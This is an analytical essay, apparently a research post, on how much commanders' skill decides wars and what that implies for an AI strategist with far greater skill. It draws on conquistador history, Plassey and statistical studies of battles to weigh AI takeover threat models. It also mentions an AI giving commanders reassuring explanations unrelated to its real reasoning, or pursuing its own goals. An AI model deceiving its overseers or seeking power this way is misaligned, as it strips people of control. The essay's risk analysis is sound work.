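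Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease, and that even a 90% loss would only have reduced the odds against the Spaniards from about 10,000-to-1 to about 1,000-to-1. He also thought the first epidemics killed closer to half the population, and they killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He added a caveat limiting the essay's lesson to periods of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests.

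The order of events partly supports him. Cortés had seized the emperor and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the Aztecs, but that position collapsed in the summer of 1520, and he took the city for good only after the epidemic. In Peru, Barnett is clearly right that disease created the opening. But the Inca state had not fallen apart when Pizarro arrived, and his whole method depended on Atahualpa's subjects continuing to obey Atahualpa.

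Technology is a more serious alternative to cunning as an explanation for the Spanish victory in the Americas. A commenter quoted a military historian who thinks that steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined formations would each probably have been enough, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Another commenter stressed horses, because European infantry had taken centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge and the Incas had no time to learn. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the Spaniards' technologies, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns.

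Kokotajlo accepts that technology was the main factor, but doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he adds that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that the enemy came close to wiping them out several times. Steel and horses could win a day's battle against enormous odds, but 500 men could not have fought such battles every day for weeks. They needed diplomacy to stop most of their potential enemies from attacking.

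Ships raise the same problem for Afonso. The historian says that nothing else afloat in the Indian Ocean could beat a Portuguese warship, and a commenter notes that whoever controlled the sea could also starve a coastal garrison. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso fought many of his battles on land, attacking or defending port cities. But Afonso chose his targets from the sea, and a city-state such as Malacca had no empire behind it. His case is a good example of a small force beating larger ones, but a poor one of taking over a continent.

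The role of native allies is harder to assess. About 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was Mesoamerican, so the war could be called a revolt against the Aztecs with some Spanish participants. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting and probably didn't need a genius to persuade them. Kokotajlo treats the role of allies as the main lesson, describing a military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you, in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. In this respect, war is closer to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, than to chess, where captured pieces leave the game.

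If each conquest makes the next one easier in this way, a small difference in skill could have a very large effect. A commenter on the talk compares this to an epidemic, in which a disease dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people, but at 1.1 spreads until it runs out of people to infect. Similarly, a conqueror who gains slightly more from each victory than he loses in winning it might keep going until there was nobody left to conquer. Something usually stops the process, though. Another commenter found that large premodern empires rarely grew past about 60 million people, and that those that did soon split. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and broke up in a war of succession.

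These three men may also be famous because the failures are forgotten. Kokotajlo writes in his essay that there weren't many failed attempts, which seems too strong. In the talk he mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Juan Ponce de León died after a failed attempt to settle Florida. In another discussion Kokotajlo guessed one or two failures for every success of similar size. Even one success in three would be remarkable at such odds, but in the successful cases, the Aztecs and Incas each had an emperor to seize. The Maya had none, and their last independent city held out until 1697.

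### Cleverness or experience

Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese had an advantage over the people they conquered because of their experience. They were no more intelligent, and he doesn't claim they were. Portugal had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century. Pizarro had spoken to Cortés before he set out, while the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' fate, so Atahualpa did not expect a kidnapping. Kokotajlo contrasts this with Japan in the 1850s, when an American fleet arrived to force the country open. The Japanese government had followed foreign affairs through Dutch and Chinese visitors, and the Dutch had warned it that the fleet was coming. The man in charge stayed well away from the Americans, and Japan modernised without being conquered, though Kokotajlo suspects that its greater unity mattered more than its knowledge of foreigners.

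This makes the conquistadors an imperfect substitute for a gap in intelligence. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as greater experience. That is possible, but his cases don't test it. He adds that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning. This holds for the conclusion that small forces can conquer large ones, but not for any conclusion about strategy. If the conquistadors won entirely because of steel and horses, their victories aren't evidence of what better planning can achieve.

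Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors can't all have been exceptional commanders, so another Spaniard in Cortés's place might have done nearly as well. If so, the choice of Spanish commander mattered little, even though the gap between the two sides was enormous. Someone who studied only wars between European armies would have found that such commanders made little difference, and could not have predicted from this what a few hundred Spaniards would do in Mexico. This supports the pessimists, who argue in much the same way that small differences among human generals don't rule out a large advantage for a superhuman AI.

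The cases also complicate Patel's argument about authority. Millions of people trusted Atahualpa and accepted his authority, and Pizarro used that for months by holding him prisoner.

### Plassey

Kokotajlo mentions the Battle of Plassey, in Bengal, as another victory by a heavily outnumbered force. In June 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against roughly 50,000 under the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah. The Company had secretly agreed with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, to put him on the throne. He and his fellow conspirators kept most of the nawab's army out of the fighting. A rainstorm also soaked the nawab's gunpowder, while the Company's gunners had covered theirs. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

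Most of the 50,000 men facing Clive's 3,000 at Plassey weren't fighting him, so a list of battles that gave only the troop numbers would exaggerate his tactical skill. Buying off an army is certainly a better plan than attacking it, and it counts as strategy if the term is defined widely enough. But Clive did not create the opportunity on his own. Bengal's bankers and nobles had turned against the nawab for their own reasons, and the Company had the money and soldiers to make its promises believable. Plassey is good evidence that a ruler can lose most of his apparent strength if his subordinates change sides, but weak evidence about exceptional ability, because competent people have arranged such betrayals throughout history.

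### Plans that look like mistakes

If a superhuman strategist's best moves look like blunders, the people it advises will have trouble deciding whether to follow them. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) illustrates this with the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses Grant decided to march a Union army deep into enemy territory, cut loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman, also a very able general, thought the enemy would happily have manoeuvred for a year to get Grant into such a position. Sherman did his part anyway, and the city fell.

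Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect advanced AI to propose plans that seem wrong to commanders but may be decisive. They argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand quickly, because a machine that learns by playing against itself doesn't need human rules of thumb. Asking the machine to explain may not help. It could give a reassuring explanation that had little to do with how it arrived at the plan, and a staff in the middle of a battle would have no time to check. A commander would then have to stake lives on a plan he can't judge, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who trusts his own machine.

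Grant's plan was less alien than this suggests. Sherman understood it but disagreed about the risk, and he went along with it partly because he knew and trusted Grant. The example was also chosen in hindsight, and many plans that horrify experienced officers really are bad. A commander who can't tell a brilliant plan from a terrible one also can't tell whether it serves his goals or the AI's.

Hill and Blair propose a remedy based on artillery practice, in which crews fire only if independent calculations of the aim agree. Several separately developed AI systems would study the same problem. The commander would receive the plans on which they agreed, and people would look for errors in the data or the models where they disagreed. This would catch many mistakes, though not those that all the systems share. It would also tend to reject any plan that only the best system could find, much as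 a vote among Grant's generals might well have stopped the march on Vicksburg.

Commanders could instead let a system plan small operations and track the results, which is roughly how Sherman came to trust Grant. That takes time, and success in small operations might not carry over to a decision on which the whole war depends. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which simulated a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders in the simulation hesitated to act on the AI's recommendations and slowed down to question its logic. A government might therefore get much less from a superhuman strategist than it could offer, at least at first. An AI acting for itself would not have to convince a commander, but it would still have to persuade any people whose help it needed.

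## How much difference commanders have been measured to make

The optimists' first premise is that differences in skill between commanders explain only a small share of the variance in who wins, but there is no accepted figure for that share. In one large collection of battles, the side that historians considered better led won about nine times in ten, and their ratings are associated with about 27% of the variance in results, which isn't small. In a study of 945 engagements between France and its enemies, the statistical model accounts for only about 7% of the variance, even though one of its factors is whether Napoleon was in command.

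Measuring the commander effect properly would require assigning generals to armies at random and comparing their results. Governments don't do this, so researchers rely on historians' opinions, win–loss records and the occasional change of command. The estimates differ largely because each method mixes up the general's decisions with something different, such as the quality of the army or the result itself.

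### Ratings from historians who know who won

In 1983 a US Army agency hired the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, which Trevor Dupuy had founded, to compile details of 601 battles. Later versions of the list have 660, fought between 1600 and 1982. The list gives figures for troops, guns, tanks and air sorties, along with military historians' judgements of factors that can't be counted, including which side had the better leadership.

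In *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees*, a 2001 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Coban sorted these judgements into three groups and compared them with the results. Draws count as successes for the defender.

| Historians' rating | Battles | Attacker won | Defender won or drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker better led | 168 | 155 (92%) | 13 (8%) |
| Neither side better led | 357 | 206 (58%) | 151 (42%) |
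| Defender better led | 100 | 12 (12%) | 88 (88%) |

The correlation between rating and result is 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the rating accounts for about 27% of the variance in results (0.52 squared). The ratio of the attacker's troops to the defender's has a correlation of only 0.13 with the result, which is less than 2% of the variance. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000), an earlier thesis on the same battles, reports that attackers won 60% of the time overall and 68% when they had at least three times as many men as the defender, the advantage soldiers have long believed an attacker needs.

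The side with the higher leadership rating won 243 of the 268 battles in this table. This would seriously undermine premise 1 if the ratings measured skill, but the people who assigned them already knew who had won. Even if leadership made no difference, historians looking for a reason for each result could have produced almost exactly this table by calling the winner better led nine times out of ten.

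Coban suspected that historians may have favoured the winner when they rated training and morale. The ratings for initiative fit this suspicion. They have a correlation of 0.45 with the result, and it is hard to say which side had the initiative without knowing how the battle went. Defenders whom the historians credited with the initiative won all 24 of their battles. A historian can judge training from what an army did before the battle, and the training ratings have a correlation of only 0.17 with the result. Training may really matter less than leadership or initiative, but hindsight would produce the same pattern.

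The historians credited the loser with better leadership in only 25 battles, and the winner had more troops in 22 of them. This may be because well-led armies rarely lose unless they are outnumbered, or because historians are reluctant to praise a beaten general unless he was outnumbered.

The ratings could also understate the effect of leadership, because they have only three categories and the historians saw no difference in more than half of the battles. But hindsight is probably the bigger problem. Coban left casualty ratios out of the forecasting models, even though the ratios sort 78% of the battles correctly, because nobody knows the casualties until a battle is over. The leadership ratings also depend on hindsight, since the historians knew who had won. The 27% measures how closely historians associate good leadership with winning, and the true share is probably a good deal lower.

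Researchers could avoid hindsight by using only facts fixed before the battle, such as a general's years of service or earlier victories. In a 1980 study of land battles, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton examined the characteristics of both generals and armies. But earlier victories are an imperfect measure of a general's skill, because a man who has won ten battles in a row may owe them to an excellent army that he will probably still have for the eleventh.

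Coban also used classification trees to examine whether the importance of leadership has changed over time. A classification tree splits battles by the factor that best separates victories from defeats, then splits each resulting group the same way, and so on. Coban built 533 of them, each from 125 consecutive battles. Leadership was the most informative factor in the earliest battles, initiative became important in the First World War, and from the Second World War on, the numbers of tanks and air sorties were the most informative.

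This fits the idea that generals matter less in industrial war. However, the earlier battles had no tanks or aircraft to count, so some other factor had to rank first. Many of the later entries are also engagements within a larger campaign, where the commander was carrying out someone else's plan.

### Who agrees to fight

Several other studies have also found that numbers matter surprisingly little, as the correlation of 0.13 suggests. The American analyst Willard looked at 1,088 battles between 1618 and 1905 and concluded that the ratio of forces did not explain who won. The Dupuy Institute has published a comparison of Willard's battles with a set of Second World War engagements, and force ratios were poor predictors in both. By contrast, *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) found that numerical superiority remained crucial in battles from 1600 to 1973. The paper treated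 victory as the output of inputs such as troops, leadership, morale and surprise, and found that the human factors still mattered too, despite progress in weapons.

Lists of battles understate the advantage of a larger army, partly because armies choose whether to fight. In an invented example, 100 armies each face an enemy three times their size. Sixty have no good position and would lose 95% of the time, so they retreat. The other forty hold a fortress or a river line, so they stay and fight, and they lose 68% of the time. A list of battles would include only those forty, so it would show the larger attackers winning 68% of the time. If all 100 armies had fought, the attackers would have won about 84% of the time (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 68%). The list would also leave out the ground that the attackers' numbers gained them without a fight when the sixty retreated.

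Troop counts can also be misleading. In the most lopsided defeat in Coban's data, a Bengali army lost to the British in 1757 after attacking with more than sixteen times as many men. This is evidently the Battle of Plassey, where most of the Bengali army had no intention of fighting.

Leadership and numbers also affect each other's figures. In Coban's data, the better-led side tended to have fewer troops, with a correlation of −0.14. Good generals may accept battles against odds that other generals would refuse, or governments may send the biggest armies to the commanders who need them most. Either way, numbers will look less useful than they are, because the side that has them tends to lack good leadership. A standard formula corrects for this by asking how much numbers matter when leadership stays the same:

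(0.13 + 0.52 × 0.14) / (1 − 0.14²) ≈ 0.21

So the apparent effect of numbers rises by more than half, from 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations of the result for each standard deviation of the force ratio. This may be partly why Rotte and Schmidt, who estimated the effects of the various factors together, thought numbers so important.

Hindsight could also produce the −0.14 correlation between leadership and numbers. A historian who sees a small army beat a large one will look for an explanation, and good leadership is the obvious candidate. If that caused the correlation, better generals didn't tend to have fewer men, and the formula corrects for a pattern that exists only in the ratings. Training gives some reason to think the pattern is real, because its correlation with numbers is almost the same, at −0.13, and historians have less need to guess at how well an army was trained.

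Some generals are also better than others at choosing their battles. A general who fights only when he is likely to win will have a good record, even if he is ordinary at fighting them. Choosing well is part of generalship, and for a strategist it may be the most important part. But lists of battles are a poor measure of this skill. Many of Nolan's winners refused battle and let the enemy wear himself out, and datasets of battles leave out the ones that were refused. A general with a fearsome reputation might gain a province because the enemy didn't dare to defend it. The enemies who do fight him will tend to be strong, so he may win a smaller share of his battles than he would against opponents picked at random.

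### Napoleon as a variable

The closest thing to a measurement of a commander's effect on battles concerns Napoleon. Hickman (2023), in *Butcher's Bills*, took 945 land engagements between 1792 and 1815 from a reference book by Digby Smith. Most earlier studies used only major battles, but Hickman included sieges, raids and skirmishes too. The French won 442, lost 470 and drew the rest. Hickman's model predicts the result from the ratio of troops, the period, the number of national armies involved, whether the fighting took place in Russia or in Spain and Portugal, and whether Napoleon commanded.

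With the other factors held constant, having Napoleon in command multiplied the French odds of a better result by about five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance of winning without him would become about an 83% chance with him. The estimate is imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from about 2.7 to 9.4 times, but even the low end is a large effect for one man.

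In this model, extra troops helped much less than Napoleon did. Each whole step in the ratio of French to enemy troops, such as from equal numbers to two to one, raised the odds of winning by about 29%. On that scale, Napoleon was worth as much as going from equal numbers to more than seven to one, which is hard to believe. The ratios probably include some extreme values, since the French averaged more than four times as many troops as the enemy in the engagements they won. An army that outnumbers a small garrison by fifty to one is hardly more likely to win than one that outnumbers it by ten to one, so such cases make each step look less useful than it is in an ordinary battle.

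The model as a whole explains only about 7% of the variation in results, which Hickman calls disappointing. The figure for Napoleon can still be large because he fought about sixty battles, so he commanded in at most a small fraction of the 945 engagements, and his presence can't explain the results of the others.

It is less clear how much of the fivefold difference was due to Napoleon's decisions. As Wellington pointed out, he also had the advantages of being head of state. Hickman's model omits troop quality, morale and terrain because the records are too patchy, and it doesn't account for who commanded the enemy. Its estimate therefore combines Napoleon's own effect with the effects of the circumstances in which he usually fought.

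Napoleon's enemies also chose when to fight him. In 1813 the allied powers adopted the Trachenberg Plan, under which any army that met Napoleon himself would fall back while the others attacked his marshals. This would have made the marshals' records worse and widened the gap between their records and his. But the allies meant to face him only when they had united their armies, as they did at Leipzig, and that would have made his own record worse.

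Lotzin (2013), in *The Emperor on the Battlefield*, tested Wellington's remark about 40,000 men using 158 major battles from the same reference book. According to Hickman, Lotzin found that Napoleon's presence doubled the French odds of winning for every 17,000 French soldiers on the field. That is a factor of four for an army of 34,000, not far from Hickman's five, but a factor of sixteen for an army of 68,000. Both studies found a large effect, but they differ on whether it grew with the size of the army. Such growth would make sense if Napoleon's talent lay in directing many units at once, or if his largest armies had the best troops.

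Neither study shows how much commanders in general differ, because both compare one exceptional man with everyone else. A researcher would have to estimate a separate effect for each of hundreds of generals, then measure how much those effects vary. Nobody appears to have published such a study of battle outcomes. Hickman didn't attempt one for the Napoleonic Wars, reasoning that there were too many other commanders and their roles were too limited.

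### Wins above replacement

Ethan Arsht scored 6,619 generals using a baseball statistic called "wins above replacement", which estimates how many more games a team wins with a particular player than it would with an ordinary substitute. Arsht estimated each side's chance of winning a battle from the numbers of troops, then gave the general the difference between the result and that chance. The military website We Are The Mighty uses the example of the battle of Borodino in 1812, where Napoleon had slightly more men than the Russian commander, Mikhail Kutuzov. An ordinary general in Napoleon's place would have had about an even chance, so Napoleon gets 0.49 of a win for his victory, and Kutuzov gets −0.49.

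The scores add up over a career, and Napoleon has the highest total. Long careers help, because a general who is slightly better than average will score ten times as much in forty battles as in four.

For nearly everyone else, the scores are mostly luck. The generals on the list fought about one and a half battles each, and in an even battle a general who makes no difference still gains or loses about half a win. A general good enough to turn an even chance into a 60% chance would average 0.1 of a win per battle, while luck typically moves the average of n battles by 0.5/√n. He would need to fight 100 battles for the effect of his skill to be twice the typical effect of luck. Hardly any general has commanded in that many battles, though some fighter aces had that many combats.

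Napoleon's record is long and extreme enough to rule out luck. A general with an even chance in each of sixty battles would expect to lose thirty, give or take about four, and Napoleon lost nine. But the method attributes to the general everything that troop numbers don't explain, including his army's training, its weapons and the ground it fought on. Tolstoy attributed the same remainder to the spirit of the troops.

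The score also leaves out what happens after a battle. Kutuzov loses about half a win for Borodino, but strategically his year went much better than that of Napoleon, who then occupied Moscow with only 95,000 men left, found the city burning, and had to retreat.

### Captains and their deserters

Statistical estimates are much more reliable for junior officers, because there are so many of them. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) uses records of 2.2 million soldiers to study Union Army captains in the American Civil War. A captain led a company of about 100 men, most of them volunteers. About one soldier in ten deserted, and the army executed only 147 deserters during the war, so a captain could not rely on fear to keep his men.

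To measure how well captains led, Ferrara and his colleagues counted desertions in weeks when a company saw no fighting. They compared each count with the number expected from the company's size and type, where the men came from, which colonel they served under and what was happening across the army that week. They used the difference associated with each captain, his fixed effect, as the measure of his quality as a leader. They then looked at 19 major battles. Over the day of the battle and the next two days, desertions rose by 2.5% in companies whose captains were better than the median and by 4.3% in the others. Having a captain one standard deviation better reduced a soldier's chance of deserting on the main day of a battle by 1.6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.9%.

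The study addresses several of the problems that spoil comparisons between generals. It measures a captain's quality in quiet weeks, so the result of a battle can't influence the measure. Good captains weren't simply given good companies, since a captain's fixed effect was unrelated to how many men had deserted under his predecessor. The study also uses the deaths of captains, which changed a company's leader more or less at random. When the replacement was a better captain, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7%.

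Better captains didn't keep their companies out of danger either. Ferrara and colleagues measured positions on 125 battle maps and found that their companies stood no further from the enemy than others. Those companies lost more men in battle, and their captains were more likely to die, probably because they led from the front.

The identity of a company's captain also explained more of the variation in desertion than the identity of its colonel or general. But desertion is the wrong outcome for judging generals, so this isn't good evidence that they matter little. A captain knew his men and lived with them, while a general might never have spoken to most of them. A general could send thousands of soldiers into a hopeless attack without any of them deserting. The paper says that it measured the ability to hold a group together, and that leadership has other sides, such as planning.

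The study is strong evidence that individual leaders can make a measurable difference in war, but the leaders it measured were captains, and the skill wasn't strategy. It also found that the army was no more likely to promote its better captains than its worse ones, which has some bearing on how generals got their jobs.

### A division that changed commanders

Historians can sometimes compare how the same force fought under two commanders. The British 51st Highland Division had an excellent reputation in North Africa and Sicily under Major-General Douglas Wimberley. Major-General Charles Bullen-Smith replaced him in 1943, and the division did badly after it landed in Normandy in June 1944. Its attack on St Honorine failed, and so did a night attack at Colombelles. General Bernard Montgomery reported that the division "cannot fight the Germans successfully" and dismissed Bullen-Smith on 26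 July.

King (2017), in *Why did 51st Highland Division Fail?*, argues that the main cause was the new commander, Bullen-Smith. Montgomery, who blamed him too, had an interest in faulting a subordinate, but the division's own officers agreed and were relieved to see Bullen-Smith go. The obvious alternative explanation is that Normandy was harder, since the Highlanders had fought in open country, mostly on the attack, and now spent weeks defending thick woods under constant shelling. King answers that the 6th Airborne Division, which held the position next to them, was just as unprepared for a defensive role and had twice as many casualties, yet its morale held up.

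The comparison with the 6th Airborne is useful but not quite fair, because airborne troops were a select group. The Highlanders had also been fighting for two years, and a division with an outstanding record is more likely to get worse than better, whoever commands it. King notes that the 3rd Infantry Division lost its commander on 15 June and still performed adequately, which suggests that a division can sometimes change generals without much effect. He also cautions that one case can't prove a theory.

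Kılıç (2024), in *Assessing the Role of Military Leaders' Attributes in Military Effectiveness*, compares a whole army before and after a change of leadership. The Ottoman army suffered a disastrous defeat in the First Balkan War of 1912–13. The war minister, Enver Pasha, then purged the officer corps, and the army held off the Allied landings at Gallipoli in 1915–16. Kılıç collected information on about 900 commanders and argues that the new ones were more competent and that this helped win the campaign. But defending a narrow peninsula against a landing is a different task from fighting several neighbours at once. The statistical part of the thesis also measures commanders' success by their promotions, and armies tend to promote officers who happened to be on the winning side.

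In The Dupuy Institute's *Command and Combat Effectiveness*, a summary of King's article, a reader compares generals with the coaches of professional sports teams. The reader says that most coaches make little difference, and that a bad one can ruin a team but very few are bad. Shawn Woodford, the historian who wrote the summary, finds it plausible that command has an effect only at the extremes, because most commanders probably fall into a broad middle range of competence. He adds that it might usually be hard to separate what a general and his staff contribute from the leadership of the officers and sergeants below them. If he is right, premise 1 holds for most battles, in which one middling general faces another, but an army could still gain a great deal by removing a very bad commander, such as Bullen-Smith, or finding an exceptional one, such as Napoleon.

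## What a small share of variance says about a far better strategist

Suppose the optimists are right that differences in generalship explain only a small share of the variance in battle results, say 4%. Premise 2 of their argument is that such a figure shows how much skill can matter in war. Even 4% can reflect a gap in skill large enough to matter when a government chooses its commanders. Suppose half the commanders in a sample win 60% of their battles and the other half, with similar armies and opponents, win 40%. Each half's win rate is 0.1 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance due to skill is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The variance of a yes-or-no result with even odds is 0.25, so skill explains 4% of the variance.

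Any one factor nearly always explains a small share of the variance in a single yes-or-no result, because most of the variance is luck unless the result is close to certain. In a 1986 draft reply to Abelson's baseball paper, the biostatistician James Hanley attributed the paradox to this and to the fact that skill has no chance to add up over one turn at bat. In an even starker case from medicine, *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a calculation that aspirin explained 0.11% of the variance in who had a heart attack, although it cut the risk roughly in half.

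The pessimists' objection, though, concerns a gap in skill much larger than any between human commanders.

### Pilots who had already passed the test

A measured correlation weakens when the sample covers only a narrow part of a factor's possible range, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In a study of how they selected pilots in the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let 1,036 men into training whatever their scores on a set of aptitude tests. Normally they admitted only men who did well. The combined score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18 among the 136 men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. Squared, those correlations mean the score accounted for 41% of the variance in the whole group and 3% among the 136. A coordination test had a correlation of 0.40 in the whole group and −0.03 among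 the 136.

Someone who had seen only the 136 might have concluded that aptitude hardly matters for pilots. The pessimists think historians of generalship are in the same position, because they study only people who had already become commanders.

There is a standard formula for estimating what the correlation would be in a wider sample. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives it for users of the statistical language R, and in slightly different notation it is

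r_wide = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample, and u is the ratio of the factor's standard deviation in the wide sample to that in the narrow one. A 4% share of variance means a correlation of 0.2. If skill varied five times as widely, the formula would give a correlation of 1/√1.96, or about 0.71, and the share would be 51%.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result. Of every 100 units of variance in the narrow sample, 4 are associated with skill and 96 with everything else. Making the spread of skill five times as wide multiplies its variance by 25 (5 × 5), from 4 units to 100. Everything else still accounts for 96 units, so skill's share of the total is 100 out of 196, or 51%.

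Only the mix of commanders has changed in this calculation, so a given improvement in skill helps exactly as much as it did before. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, show this with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores have a correlation of 0.60 with their performance. When they keep only the half with the higher scores, the correlation falls to 0.398, but the line that predicts performance from the score stays where it was. Judging a superhuman strategist requires the slope of that line, whereas the share of variance depends on both that slope and the spread of skill in the sample.

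The formula assumes that the line is straight and that results scatter equally widely around it at every level of skill. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, a guide for the US Air Force, report that the correction is too small on average and less accurate when selection has been extreme. For example, if the wartime pilots' scores followed a bell curve, removing the bottom 87% would have left a standard deviation about 43% as large, which makes u about 2.3. Starting from the correlation of 0.18 among the qualified men, the formula would then predict 0.39 for the whole group, well below the true 0.64. With only 136 men, much of that gap could be due to chance.

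A value of 5 for u is also hard to reach. In Dunbar and Linn's figures, keeping only the top 5% of candidates reduces the standard deviation to 37% of its original value, so putting all the rejected candidates back would make u only 2.7. To reach 5, the sample would probably need to include the kind of commanders who never enter the ordinary selection process.

Carretta and Ree stress that the right wide group is the one the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. They disagree with Damos, who argued in 1996 that the uncorrected correlation is usually the best guide when choosing pilots, since no airline will ever test a random sample of the public. Damos's point is fair for a war ministry choosing between two human generals. Both come from the same narrow group, so the small share of variance describes that choice well enough, but the argument doesn't help a ministry choosing between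 a general and a machine.

A sample's spread can also be too wide, which inflates the correlation. Carretta and Ree describe a hypothetical student who compares only the top and bottom fifths of a sample on a personality test and finds a correlation of 0.53. Correcting for the missing middle reduces it to 0.27. Popular military history has a similar bias because it mostly covers geniuses and bunglers.

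### A model battle

A simple model can show what a small share of variance implies when the gap in skill is very large. Suppose a side's score in a battle is the sum of its advantage in skill, its advantage in material and a chance term, and that the side wins if its score is above zero. The three parts vary independently from battle to battle, each along a bell curve centred on zero. Skill accounts for 5% of the variance in the score, material for 30% and chance for 65%. These numbers are invented, but an optimist should find them favourable.

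If the total variance is 1, the standard deviations are the square roots of the shares: 0.22 for skill, 0.55 for material and 0.81 for chance. A side with equal material and a skill advantage of three standard deviations starts with a lead of 3 × 0.22, or about 0.67. It loses only if bad luck outweighs that lead, which takes luck more than 0.83 standard deviations below average. On a bell curve, luck that bad happens about one time in five, so the side wins about 80% of the time. The other entries in this table come from the same calculation.

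| Skill advantage, in standard deviations | Chance of winning with equal material | Chance of winning when two standard deviations behind in material |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 87% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 92% |

In the sample behind all these figures, skill explains 5% of the variance. Historians who studied it would correctly report that material explains six times as much, and that a typical difference between commanders raises the better one's chance of winning an even battle only to about 61%. If they recorded only wins and losses, they would find that skill explains nearer 3%, because a narrow win would count the same as a rout. A side with a skill advantage of ten standard deviations would still win almost every even battle, and most battles in which it was badly outmatched in material.

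Only about one side in 44 is at least two standard deviations behind in material. In this model, one standard deviation of material affects the outcome as much as √(0.30/0.05), or about 2.4, standard deviations of skill, so a side two standard deviations behind in material needs a skill advantage of about 4.9 standard deviations to make the battle even.

Ten standard deviations is also an enormous advantage. The standard deviation here measures the typical gap between two opposing commanders, which is larger than one commander's typical distance from the average. A commander with that advantage over an average opponent would be about 14 standard deviations of individual ability above the average. If ability follows a bell curve, we wouldn't expect anyone who has ever lived to reach even seven. The model describes what would follow from such a gap, but it isn't evidence that a machine could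 achieve one.

### Where skill might stop helping

The optimists can reasonably reply that the table assumes every extra standard deviation of skill adds the same amount to the score, when the gains may shrink as skill rises. A competent general already avoids the worst mistakes and a very good one finds most of the openings, so there may be little left for a better one to find. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a careful child. The attacker choosing between north and south had a skill ceiling of this kind, at 44%.

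Suppose that perfect play in the model battle is worth four standard deviations, and that further ability adds nothing. A strategist whose advantage would otherwise be ten then gets the results in the row for four, so the outmatched side wins about 40% of its battles instead of 92%. Whether a superhuman strategist turns a likely defeat into a likely victory therefore depends on how much perfect play is worth, which the variance shares of 5%, 30% and 65% don't measure.

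More ordinary battles wouldn't supply that number. In 600 battles, the model would produce one or two in which the commanders differed by three standard deviations or more, and most likely none in which they differed by four, so a line that keeps rising would fit the data as well as one that goes flat at four. Dunbar and Linn recommend looking at a plot of the data to see whether the relationship has a ceiling, but this works only when there are points near the ceiling.

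The evidence from pilots doesn't settle this either, although it is a good example of range restriction. The Army Air Forces widened their sample downwards, by admitting men they would normally have rejected, and found that weak candidates did badly. The pessimists want to widen the sample upwards, past the best commander who ever lived. A man with poor coordination may well crash, but it doesn't follow that someone with ten times the coordination of an ace would fly much better than the ace.

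Professional sport shows how hard it is to tell whether skill has a limited effect on winning or the competitors are just similar in skill. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) uses betting odds to estimate the strength of every team in four North American leagues. When two randomly chosen teams meet on neutral ground, the better one typically has a 67% chance of winning in basketball and 56% in baseball. Team strengths are 3.6 times as spread out in basketball. But the study measures strength by its effect on the chance of winning, so the narrow spread in baseball could mean that the teams are nearly equal in ability, or that a given difference in ability has less effect on who wins. Major-league results alone can't show which explanation is right, but games between a major-league team and a school team would help.

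Abelson remarks that even the best batters fail most of the time. They face the best pitchers in the world, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how well they would do against poor pitchers, or of how well a far better batter would do.

The edge would be very small only if the ceiling were close to the level of ordinary generals. If perfect play were worth only one standard deviation, it would raise the outmatched side's chances from 9% to 14%, but then great generals could hardly stand out from competent ones. Hickman's estimate that Napoleon would win 83% of even battles corresponds to an advantage of about 3.5 standard deviations in the model. Some of that advantage came from his troops and his power as ruler, so his decisions were probably worth less. If his decisions accounted for all 3.5, a ceiling of four would mean that he was already close to perfect.

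Optimists can believe that, and some historians of Napoleon might agree. But the flattening argument then needs a claim about how close the best humans have come to perfection, and the share of variance is no evidence for one. Even a ceiling of four would let a superhuman strategist raise the outmatched side's chances from 9% to 40%, which most people wouldn't call a small edge. The straight line could also underestimate the edge, if a good enough strategist found kinds of move that no general had thought of.

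### Small edges over a long war

Everything so far concerns a single battle. Abelson's solution to the baseball paradox is that the effects of skill accumulate over a season, while luck tends to cancel out. By his figures, skill would explain about 61% of the differences between players' averages over 500 turns at bat, compared with a third of 1% for a single turn. Skill also adds up across a team, because scoring a run usually takes several hits close together. Similarly, a campaign plan that needs three successes in a row works 12.5% of the time if each has an even chance, and about 22% if each has a 60% chance.

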